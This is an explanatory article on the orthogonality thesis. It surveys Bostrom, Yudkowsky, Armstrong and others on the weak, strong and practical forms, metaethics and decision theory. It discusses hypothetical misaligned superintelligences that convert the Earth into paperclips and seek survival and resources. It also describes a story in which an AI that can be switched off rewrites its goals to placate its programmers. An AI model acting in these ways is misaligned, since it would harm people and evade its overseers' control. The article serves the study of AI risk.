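# The orthogonality thesis: its weak and strong forms, moral realism, and the risk from advanced AI

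## What does the orthogonality thesis say?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any ultimate goal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. A machine could therefore be brilliant at achieving its goals even if those goals were worthless or terrible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and repeated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use it as a premise because, if the thesis is true, the builders of very capable systems cannot count on greater intelligence to bring good values with it.

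### Bostrom's wording

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could "in principle" have "more or less any final goal".

"Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If intelligence runs along the bottom and final goals run up the side, moving right makes an agent more intelligent without changing its goal. Each point is a possible agent, so an agent of low or high intelligence could want to cure disease or to count sand. Goals have no natural order, unlike levels of intelligence, so the vertical axis is closer to a list than a scale, but the argument doesn't depend on the order. The graph shows only which combinations can exist, not how common they are, so finding that most of today's intelligent agents are kind would not refute Bostrom's thesis.

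"In principle" makes this a claim about possibility, and "more or less" allows exceptions. A commenter on *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the explanatory website Arbital, pointed out that "more or less" could exclude the very highest levels of intelligence, but thought Bostrom meant to exclude only low ones. The exceptions Bostrom goes on to list are most naturally read that way. This matters because people expect the danger to come from the most intelligent systems.

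### Intelligence, final goals and paperclips

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out how to bring about a given result. An agent is intelligent in this sense if it predicts the results of its actions well and finds actions that achieve its goals, whether or not those goals are worthwhile. Bostrom chose this meaning because he wanted to work out what different kinds of systems would do, and a system that plans very well can change the world a great deal even if its goals are foolish.

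Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might well call this person irrational. An economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and whether the person acts on them. Bostrom's sense of rationality is close to the economist's, but adds great skill at getting what one wants. That skill presumably requires many true beliefs about how the world works.

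A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return, which is an instrumental goal for nearly everybody because people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with the things they care about. Philosophical Disquisitions observed that Bostrom's book never seems to define "final goal". The notion is clear enough for a program with an explicit objective but much less clear for people. Bostrom had acknowledged this in a 2003 essay, where he wrote that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no top goal at all.

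That essay, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also contains an early version of the field's stock example, the paperclip maximiser. This is a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might study metallurgy, raise money and negotiate with governments, all for the sake of paperclips. In the essay, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. It need not hate anyone to do this. (The step from an odd goal to a dangerous agent relies on a separate claim, instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources.)

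Besides the paperclip maximiser, the 2012 article describes a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi for ever. Such silly goals make the reader face the question of whether such a mind could exist, because nobody is tempted to think that the machine has discovered some deep value in sand.

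### The exceptions Bostrom grants

A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex goals, because complex goals take up memory. A thermostat, for example, has too little memory to have the goal of preserving every endangered language. Storing a description of a goal is not enough either, since a hard disk that holds the text of a constitution does not aim at constitutional government. Bostrom notes that to have a goal, an agent may need to use it in making decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. His other exception concerns minds that can modify themselves. An intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent could rewrite itself, and would probably soon lose its intelligence.

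The limits on memory and decision-making rule out agents with little intelligence and elaborate goals, but not the ones that worry people, which are highly intelligent and have simple or alien goals. An intelligent agent that wants to be stupid is also possible, though it would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom gives no other example of this kind, and he leaves open how many other goals would reduce the intelligence of the agents that hold them.

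Yudkowsky notes in the Arbital article that some odd goals dictate how an agent must think as well as what it must bring about, such as "make paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips". He does not claim that the thesis covers such goals.

### The belief it opposes

Bostrom concludes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence would share the qualities people associate with intelligence and wisdom in humans, such as curiosity, benevolence, humility and a taste for refined culture. He allows that designers might, with deliberate effort, build one that values human welfare or moral goodness. But he thinks it is no less possible, and probably easier, to build one that cares only about the decimals of pi.

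Yudkowsky once held the belief himself. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls that in 1997 he expected any superintelligence to do what was "right" automatically, and to understand rightness better than people could. Three years later, he began to worry slightly about what would happen if life were meaningless and superintelligences did not derive their motives from pure logic. He thought some people would still prefer not to be killed by the machine, so he set out to design a fallback morality for that case. For the first time, he had to think in technical terms about putting a morality into a machine, without relying on a mysterious essence of rightness.

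He later summarized the thesis in a few phrases, including "AIs are not automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), replying point by point, agreed with that phrase but said the others had too much jargon for him to be sure about them. The exchange suggests that the core claim can sound modest to an outsider.

The reasoning against hopeful predictions also applies to gloomy ones. Some people expect an AI built to make paperclips to reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. Others expect every AI, however people build it, to end up pursuing only its own survival. Yudkowsky's Arbital article calls both views "inevitabilist". Each is a claim about all possible designs, so a single counterexample would refute it. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity and that has no desire to revolt.

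### Where the idea came from

Much of the early writing warned against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in nonhuman things. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) has a chapter on the subject, with a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". Yudkowsky (2006) returned to it in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted for a book on global catastrophes. Bostrom quotes its example of old science-fiction magazine covers, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked why a giant insect would find her attractive. He treated her attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, which any creature could notice.

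Yudkowsky then imagines the artist replying that once the insect has met human women, it will realise that soft skin is nicer than a shell and re-engineer its own tastes. But a creature that likes shells has no reason to want that change. The artist is still giving the insect his own human preference, this time as its reason for changing its tastes. The hope that a paperclip maximiser will compare paperclips with human happiness and see which is better relies on similar reasoning, though someone who believes in objective moral truths will reply that happiness is objectively better than paperclips, whereas soft skin is not objectively better than a shell.

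Yudkowsky cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil to show how strong the habit is. Subjects said they believed that God can be in several places at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group, given stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, made the same mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment tested assumptions about location and attention, so it is only indirect evidence of how people imagine a machine's motives.

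In the same chapter, Yudkowsky anticipates the thesis with what he calls the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that the future will be full of them, because nobody has shown that the superintelligence would want to make them. The same step is missing from predictions that AI will wipe out humanity and from predictions that it will save millions of lives. Bostrom's two axes depend on dividing a mind into capability and motive. Yudkowsky also cautioned, in a point people repeat less often, that this division is useful but is itself a rather human way of describing minds.

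More recently, *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns against picturing AI as a runaway lawnmower as well as against picturing it as a person. It describes an AI that is more likely to be indifferent to humanity than to hate it.

The thesis has its philosophical root in the work of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who separated belief from desire and held that belief alone cannot move anyone to act. Two people may both believe that a train leaves at nine, but only the one who wants to catch it will hurry. Hume even wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky applies this idea to AI and says that an agent with that preference could still form accurate models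 of the world and search well for plans.

Philosophers call this view of belief and desire the Humean theory of motivation. It supports Bostrom's thesis because, if beliefs alone cannot move a machine to act, acquiring more true beliefs will not be enough to make it good. Bostrom does not rely on the theory, however, and he describes ways in which the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong.

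### Some terms from moral philosophy

Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume was wrong. The question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether any of them are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists agree that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. This matters for AI because a moral truth that depended on human attitudes might have no bearing on a machine without them. Among the opponents of realism, non-cognitivists think that "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval and does not purport to report a fact. Error theorists think that it does purport to report a fact, but that no such fact exists.

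Moral knowledge is knowledge of moral truths, if there are any. Realism does not guarantee it, because there could be moral facts that nobody can discover. Discovering moral facts is difficult because, as Hume argued, no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless a moral premise is added. A machine that had mastered physics and biology would not have derived any ethics from them alone. Realists have several answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews. Some compare ethics with science, where people adjust general principles and particular judgements until they support each other. Others compare it with mathematics, where people reach truths by reasoning, without needing observation.

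A simple version of motivational internalism holds that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011, *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*). Other desires may outweigh this motivation. Since depressed or exhausted people seem able to make moral judgements without being motivated by them, many internalists now restrict the claim to people who are psychologically normal, practically rational, or morally perceptive.

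Externalists deny the necessary connection. They hold that a moral judgement motivates only an agent who happens to have some relevant desire (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). They often point to the "amoralist", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them.

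Together, these ideas produce a serious objection to the orthogonality thesis, one that Philosophical Disquisitions calls the motivating belief objection. If more intelligent agents have more true beliefs, and moral realism is correct, then a superintelligence capable of moral knowledge would come to believe moral truths. If internalism is also correct, and applies to machines, those beliefs would give it some motivation to act morally, whatever goal its builders had chosen. Great intelligence could not then be combined with complete indifference to right and wrong, and part of Bostrom's graph would be empty. An error theorist denies that there are moral truths to believe, and an externalist denies that believing them must motivate. Someone who accepts both realism and internalism may still doubt that skill at planning brings moral insight. Even if the objection succeeds, it is not wholly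 reassuring, since the moral motive might be weak and the moral truth might not be what people hope. Accepting the orthogonality thesis does not require giving up moral realism. As Yudkowsky stresses in the Arbital article, the claim that a paperclip maximiser could exist does not imply that there is any reason to value paperclips.

### Logical possibility

Bostrom limits his claim in a footnote. The thesis implies that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, meaning that the description of such an agent contains no contradiction. A mile-high cathedral of matchsticks is also logically possible, however hard it would be to build. The thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing, or one that respects human beings, even if they already knew how to build the intelligence.

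Bostrom points out that even if the thesis is true, we can predict some things about a superintelligence. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they meant it to have. If it began as a detailed copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives, although copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. And some means are useful for so many goals that we can expect an intelligent agent to seek them even if we don't know its final goal.

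In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky likewise presents the thesis as a statement about the space of possible designs, not about what human researchers would want to build. Yet he values it as a premise for two practical propositions, that it is possible to build a nice AI and that if people try and fail, the AI will not decide to be nice instead. The second proposition concerns machines that people might really make, so showing that the idea of a paperclip maximiser contains no contradiction is not enough to establish it. It needs a stronger claim than the one in Bostrom's footnote, and writers have called several such claims "the orthogonality thesis".

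## How do the weak, strong and practical forms differ?

At least four claims are called the "orthogonality thesis". They concern which agents could exist, whether an unusual goal puts an agent at a disadvantage, what developers' methods produce, and whether intelligence and goals vary together.

| Claim | Statement | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | For almost every final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. | Large classes of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have |
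| Strong form | Such an agent need be no more complicated, less efficient or less stable than any other. The only difficulty is that of achieving the goal itself. | An achievable goal that burdens every agent that has it |
| Practical form | The methods people actually use to build AI can produce highly capable systems with harmful goals. | Something in those methods that always prevents this |
| Independence claim | Knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you nothing about what its goals are. | A goal that is more common, or less common, among more intelligent agents |

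### Exceptions to the weak form

The weak form needs the word "almost" because the thesis is false if it allows no exceptions, as the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong grants in *General Purpose Intelligence* before defending it. Bostrom makes an exception for agents that want to be stupid. Armstrong extends it to every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use. An agent could hardly function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years each time it checked what its goal was.

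A commenter on the Arbital article worried that exceptions could make the thesis trivial. Defenders already exclude circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. If they also exclude every other goal that proves incompatible with great intelligence, the thesis becomes the claim that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments still hold without circular preferences, because a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible. His reply deals with the example but not the general problem, which is that the weak form is informative only if its defenders keep the list of exceptions short and fix it in advance.

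"Possible" also has several meanings. In a footnote, Bostrom requires only an absence of contradiction. Armstrong asks first whether such agents could exist in theory, then whether they could exist in our universe, and then whether people could build them. The answers may differ, since no real computer could run AIXI, one of his theoretical agents, which is an idealised design for collecting as much reward as possible.

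### What the strong form adds

Yudkowsky explains the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out which plans yield the most paperclips, and they would not forget to harvest food in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people paid by the aliens would be, even superintelligent people.

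The comparison with paid workers sets aside the difficulty of the goal itself. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid, so an agent's failure to do it would not be evidence against the strong form. But the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only by having a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot made it worse at planning. Yudkowsky also counts any special difficulty in keeping a goal, or in building successors that share it, as evidence against the thesis.

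In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the thesis covers a very stupid search with enormous computing power, or only agents that use their resources efficiently. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically sophisticated. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the shortfall in efficiency must shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated, so a permanent 5% shortfall would meet only Yudkowsky's standard. When Christiano called 99% confidence in the thesis far too high, Yudkowsky wondered whether they were talking about the same thing.

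Until November 2023, the Arbital article stated the strong form as the claim that there is no extra difficulty in "creating" an intelligent agent to pursue a goal. Yudkowsky then changed the wording to refer to the "existence" of such an agent. The older wording sounds like a claim about engineering, which would bring it closer to the practical form.

### What the independence claim measures

In symbols, the independence claim is

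P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal)

for every goal and every level of intelligence. P(goal) is the probability that an agent drawn from some population has the goal. P(goal | intelligence) is the same probability once you know how intelligent the agent is.

The claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the population. The researcher Steven Byrnes raised this in a comment on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum. The population could be, for example, the intelligent programs among all 2 to the power of 8,000,000 possible programs one megabyte long. Byrnes accepts something like independence for the space of all possible intelligent algorithms. He thinks it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers will have a goal picked uniformly at random, because programmers do not pick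 programs at random. The post's author replied that a statistical relationship makes little sense without actual instances, and that most people would agree that age and death are statistically related despite the huge space of all possible old people. The author's population seems more useful for predictions about AI, since only the systems that people build could hurt anybody.

Intelligence and goals can also be independent when some goals are far more common than others. If 99% of simple systems and 99% of brilliant ones had kind goals, the two would be independent and the outlook would be good. Concluding from independence that AI will almost certainly have bad goals requires the further assumption that goals are spread roughly evenly over an enormous range, only a tiny part of which is compatible with human life.

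### An invented example

In an invented example, developers have built 1,000 AI systems by their usual methods. Of the 500 highly capable systems, 20 have harmful goals, compared with 200 of the 500 less capable ones. The example also assumes that a highly capable agent could have almost any other goal, even though nobody has built one with most of those goals.

The weak form then holds by assumption, and the practical form holds because 20 highly capable systems have harmful goals. Independence fails because 4% of the highly capable systems have harmful goals, compared with 40% of the others. In total, 220 of the 1,000 systems (22%) have harmful goals, so independence would require 110 in each group. Learning that a system is highly capable should therefore lower the probability that its goals are harmful from 22% to 4%. This is reassuring about any one system, but how reassuring it is overall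 depends on what the 20 harmful ones can do.

The figures don't settle whether the strong form is true, because harmful goals could be rarer in the capable group for more than one reason. Perhaps developers checked the goals of their best systems more carefully, and the 20 harmful ones they missed work as well as the rest. Or perhaps harmful goals tended to disrupt training, so few systems with such goals became highly capable. Only the second explanation would count against the strong form. To decide between them, one would have to compare how much computing power the 20 and the other 480 need for the same work, and whether they keep their goals over time.

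### Which claims imply which

The strong form implies the weak form for any goal that an agent could make progress on, since an agent that can be built without extra difficulty can exist. The weak form does not imply the strong form, because a paperclip maximiser might be possible but need ten times the computing power of its rivals.

Neither the weak nor the strong form implies the practical one. A mind may be possible even if no method that people use would ever produce it. Even if harmful goals put an agent at no disadvantage, every method in use might happen to instil good ones. The strong form, if true, would still remove one reason for optimism, which is that harmful goals might handicap an agent and so be eliminated during development.

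The practical form implies only part of the weak form, that some highly capable agents with harmful goals are possible. Suppose that the only goal of all 20 harmful systems in the example was a high score on some internal counter. Developers would have good reason to worry even if an intelligent agent with the goal of counting sand were impossible. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar point about Bostrom's thesis in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. The thesis entails that a superintelligence could have bad goals, but it may be logically stronger than that, so a critic could refute it without showing that superintelligence is safe. Dung also points out that the thesis, read literally, is compatible with a superintelligence being very likely to have good goals, though he grants that one might say this conflicts with its spirit.

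Independence between intelligence and goals implies neither the weak form nor the practical form. If every possible agent had the same goal, intelligence would carry no information about goals, so independence would hold even though almost every combination of the two would be impossible. Independence would also hold if all 1,000 systems in the example were harmless, because the rate of harmful goals would be 0% in both groups. It becomes alarming when some less capable systems have harmful goals. If 200 systems in the less capable group were harmful, independence would mean 200 in the highly capable group as well, instead of 20. Independence can fail even if the strong form is true, because developers can take more care over their most capable systems.

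### "Weak" and "strong" in other writers

Yudkowsky sometimes also mentions an "ultraweak" version, without defining it. He uses the word when asking whether arguments for orthogonality would equally support minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. The space of possible minds is so large that it may well contain some, but they would probably be feeble, complicated to specify or unlikely to turn up in reality. To someone who finds the desire for paperclips just as strange, an argument from the number of possible minds shows only that paperclip maximisers may exist in that space, with the same possible weaknesses. The ultraweak version therefore seems to be that such a mind exists somewhere in the space, whatever its handicaps.

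None of Yudkowsky's versions of the thesis covers every AI design. AIXI-tl, a variant of AIXI that a computer could in principle run, can only pursue goals defined in terms of its sensor inputs, such as maximizing a reward signal. Its designers could not easily give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world.

Armstrong's "strong" thesis is much closer to Yudkowsky's weak form. Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", with the exceptions he lists. He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because anyone can make an agent stupider. He does not claim to prove the restricted thesis for agents that people could build. For those, he argues for a "still weaker" thesis that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals an agent could have. This allows for some final goals that such agents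 could not have, but he thinks it keeps nearly all the practical implications of the strong thesis.

Armstrong argues that if people could construct superintelligent AI at all, there would be very little constraint on the goals it could have. This conditional claim falls short of the practical form, which concerns the methods people really use. He acknowledges that a real team will use specific methods, probably aimed at a narrow region of possible goals. He concludes that for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals and that they must work to instil the ones they want.

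Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, draw the line according to the agent's surroundings. On their strong thesis, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. On their weak thesis, there need only be some environment in which the two are compatible. They consider three kinds:

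- Where one AI is far more powerful than anything around it, they accept the orthogonality thesis in full.
- Where a few other agents are strong enough to matter, the AI will probably alter its goals somewhat to get better treatment from them. In their opening story, a paperclip maximiser that its programmers could still switch off rewrites itself to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips.
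- Where many comparable AIs compete at the edge of survival, each gives up nearly all of its original goal in favour of whatever helps it survive.

The last two kinds are counterexamples to their strong thesis but not to their weak one. Their strong thesis also differs from Yudkowsky's. An agent that wasted half its computing power because of its odd goal, but kept that goal in every environment, would fit their strong thesis but violate his.

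*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, gives "strong" a further meaning. The essay separates "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds, from "empirical orthogonality", the prediction that arbitrary and "dumb" goals remain a plausible end point after realistic training, self-modification and competition. It fully accepts the logical claim but disputes the empirical one, arguing that agents that value intelligence itself would outcompete the rest. "Strong" here refers to which minds will win, and efficiency matters only as one factor in that outcome. The essay does not predict that the winners will be kind to humans, so someone could accept its whole argument and still believe the practical form.

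### Combining is not the same as being independent

Some of the confusion goes back to Bostrom. In his 2012 article, he writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis". In his 2014 book, in a passage that *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes, he calls them "independent variables", which he explains as meaning that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. That explanation supports only the claim that every combination is possible, and statistical independence is a much stronger claim. For example, adults of almost any height can have almost any weight, but height and weight aren't independent, because taller people tend to weigh more.

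Critics sometimes attack a different claim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It objects that evolved intelligence is full of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but it concerns how abilities and goals are connected within one mind. The weak form allows them to be closely connected, provided that other minds could have other goals.

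*Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality "in design" from orthogonality "at runtime". The first means that people could build an advanced AI to pursue any goal, and the second means that the same AI could switch between arbitrary goals while running. Developers might be able to train one system to cure diseases and another to make paperclips, yet be unable to turn the first into the second without ruining it. In that case, tangled values would rule out orthogonality at runtime but not in design.

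*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes three common readings of the thesis. On the possibility reading, almost any motivation can in theory go with high intelligence. On the evidential reading, we should not in practice expect a strong relationship between the two. On the independence reading, there is almost no relationship. It objects that people defend the first reading and then rely on the others. It also says that Bostrom himself asserts a fairly strong relationship by saying that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human ones. That interpretation of Bostrom's remark seems mistaken. If simple goals are easier to build in at every level of intelligence, they will be common at every level, and knowing how intelligent an AI is still won't help us predict whether its goals are simple.

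The post's author thought that even Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" most naturally means that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations. Byrnes thought this reading unfair, and the wording supports him, because a constraint limits which goals an agent "could have", not how often agents have them.

The author ran two small polls to find out how others understood the thesis. In the first, 14 of 16 people said it implies that there is "no relationship or only an extremely weak relationship" between intelligence and goals. Somebody then pointed out that "no relationship" might mean only that neither logically implies the other. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose options that described theoretical possibility, but an early comment had called the absence of any statistical relationship "clearly false", which probably discouraged people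 from choosing that answer. The polls cannot establish which reading is more common, because they had few respondents and the wording and the comment may have affected the results. The author guessed that between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to be about independence.

The author also found loose readings in print. One paper on disaster preparedness cited Bostrom for the claim that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary". The philosopher William MacAskill, describing the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's book, wrote that the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. Neither remark is quite the independence claim, since neither compares more intelligent agents with less intelligent ones. But they go well beyond a claim of possibility, which suggests that the confusion extends beyond casual readers.

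### The opposing claims

The direct opposite of the weak form is inevitabilism, the view that all sufficiently powerful minds inevitably have certain kinds of goals. Yudkowsky defines "sufficiently powerful" by what a mind can do, such as inventing advanced technologies and building Dyson spheres, which are vast structures that capture a star's energy. Under this definition, inevitabilists can't defend their view by saying that a machine with these abilities doesn't count as intelligent because its goals are foolish.

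He also has a milder version, "pragmatic inevitability", which says that almost all humanly feasible methods of development lead to some particular goal, perhaps alongside others. This could be true even if the weak and strong forms are true, because it concerns only the methods open to people. He contrasts it with "implementation dependence", the claim that feasible methods are varied enough to yield both AI that shares our values and AI that does not. The practical form is roughly the pessimistic half of implementation dependence. Pragmatic inevitability and implementation dependence can both be true, for example if 99 methods in 100 led to machines that cared only about their own survival and the last led to a friendly one.

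Armstrong distinguishes two claims that oppose his thesis about superintelligent AI that people could build. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence of human design could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" means that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of present human motivations. Incompleteness is enough to contradict the thesis, but Armstrong argues mainly against convergence because people usually have that claim in mind. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises him for choosing so extreme a target. The post uses "convergence" to mean that motivations become steadily more predictable as intelligence rises, which might happen without their ever shrinking to a small set. Armstrong says that his argument also works against incompleteness, though less well.

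These opposing claims need not be comforting. Armstrong asks why people who expect an AI to miss its intended goal so often expect it to end up with one of a few others, when accidents and faulty design could give it any of a much wider range. Christiano thought that most of the plausible ways for orthogonality to fail would be bad news. If some goals prove unworkable for very capable agents, he thought human values were much more likely to be among them than making paperclips. He gave some weight to the possibility that powerful systems can stably pursue only certain kinds of goal, for instance because developers can train them reliably only on what their sensors report. In that case, "value loadability" might fail, which is Yudkowsky's term for the claim that at least one feasible method lets developers give an advanced AI whatever goal they choose. The weak form could then be false, and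 building a friendly AI would be harder than if it were true.

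## Why think a brilliant agent could have almost any goal?

Some defenders of the weak form appeal to the number of possible minds, and others describe how someone could make an agent with a chosen goal. Neither group has to show that anybody will build a paperclip maximiser, or that one would work as efficiently as a machine with kinder goals.

### The number of possible minds

Bostrom asks the reader to picture a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Someone who saw the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill side by side might be unable to tell which was whose, even though the two seem to have had little in common. Even an intelligent alien would probably resemble us in some ways, because evolved creatures tend to care about things like food, injury and offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these.

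Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Mind design space is wide* argues from the number of possible minds. A million bits are enough to describe 2^1,000,000 different minds. A claim that no mind has a certain property therefore has 2^1,000,000 chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has it has as many chances to be true. The article concludes that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one.

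These chances are not probabilities, because no mind can have a contradictory property, however many minds there are. The argument also isn't specific to goals, so it is open to the objection about minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky largely accepts the objection and concedes that, for anyone who doesn't already believe in orthogonality, the size of mind space supports at best the ultraweak version. He keeps the argument because it helps people stop thinking of AIs as a foreign tribe with peculiar customs.

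He makes the same concession about one argument inspired by Hume. When a mind judges that curing cancer is better than making paperclips, it does so through some process of comparison, and a differently built mind could compare differently. But some process also produces the judgement that 2 + 2 = 4, so a defender needs to identify a relevant difference between preferring paperclips and getting sums wrong. Yudkowsky answers that better and worse are not properties an agent will find in matter, so its preferences can vary without affecting its predictions about matter. Arithmetic errors can affect those predictions, since a mind that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 might put two screws in a box, add two more and expect to find five.

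### Questions of fact

Yudkowsky builds a better argument on this difference. Some philosophers dispute Hume's view that no "ought" follows from facts alone, but Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that people can settle many factual questions without any view about what ought to be. The argument has five steps:

1. Some statements rank things as better or worse, such as "it is better to be outside than inside". A statement such as "it is sunny" ranks nothing, and Yudkowsky calls it a simple fact.
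2. An agent can discover simple facts by observing and by reasoning from other simple facts. Nobody needs an opinion about what is good to find out whether it is sunny.
3. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" is a question of simple fact, and so is "Which plan would produce a large number of paperclips?"
4. An agent could therefore answer both questions very well without any view about what is good.
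5. If its designers build it to carry out the plans it finds in this way, it will make a great many paperclips.

In the last step, the machine carries out the plan with the highest paperclip count, much as a chess program plays the move with the highest score. It never concludes that it ought to make paperclips, so this step doesn't depend on how beliefs motivate people.

Some simple facts are about people's values. A paperclip maximiser with human employees would need to predict whether they will strike over unfair pay, so it would have to know what they consider unfair. It could know this without considering anything unfair itself. Yudkowsky argues that if the machine predicts with extreme accuracy what people will say and think about fairness, a critic's refusal to call this "understanding" doesn't make it any less capable.

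He does see a gap in the argument. An agent with limited time must choose which experiments to run and which questions to think about, so it has to rank them somehow. His solution is that it can rank them by how much the answers would help it make paperclips, which is again a factual matter. An agent with no curiosity would still study electromagnetism if it saw that the results would be useful later. (Whether it would do science as well as a curious agent is a question about the cost of holding an unusual goal.)

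Yudkowsky thinks a paperclip maximiser works out how many paperclips will exist, without working out what is good or justified. On his view, it is misleading to imagine that the machine has a rival morality in which paperclips are supremely good, and so to expect a very intelligent one to notice if human morality were better justified. When it takes a person apart for their atoms, it is not disagreeing with anyone about the value of human life, so we would learn nothing from watching it about whether morality is objective.

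### Designs with a free slot for the goal

Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, separates facts from goals in a formula. The standard agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

The sum runs over every possible outcome *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is the probability the agent gives *s* if it takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the score it gives *s*. P represents the agent's beliefs and U represents its goal.

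Suppose a machine must decide what to do with a meadow where 40 larks nest. If it builds a factory there, it has an 80% chance of making 1,000 paperclips and a 20% chance of making none, and the larks will leave either way. If it rents a workshop in town, it will certainly make 500 paperclips and the larks will stay. If U is the number of paperclips, the factory scores 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 0 = 800 and the workshop scores 500, so the machine builds the factory. If U is the number of nesting larks, the factory scores 0 and the workshop scores 40, so the machine rents the workshop. The machine has the same beliefs and uses the same method of choosing in both cases.

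Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true for a machine whose designers write U into its program, because they could write in a different U. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes, but does not establish, that knowledge is separate from values. That is a good reason not to treat the formula as a description of every mind. But the weak form needs only one design that has a replaceable U and allows for highly intelligent agents. We can't tell from the formula alone whether such a design is possible, because it leaves out how the agent arrives at its probabilities and how it searches through its options.

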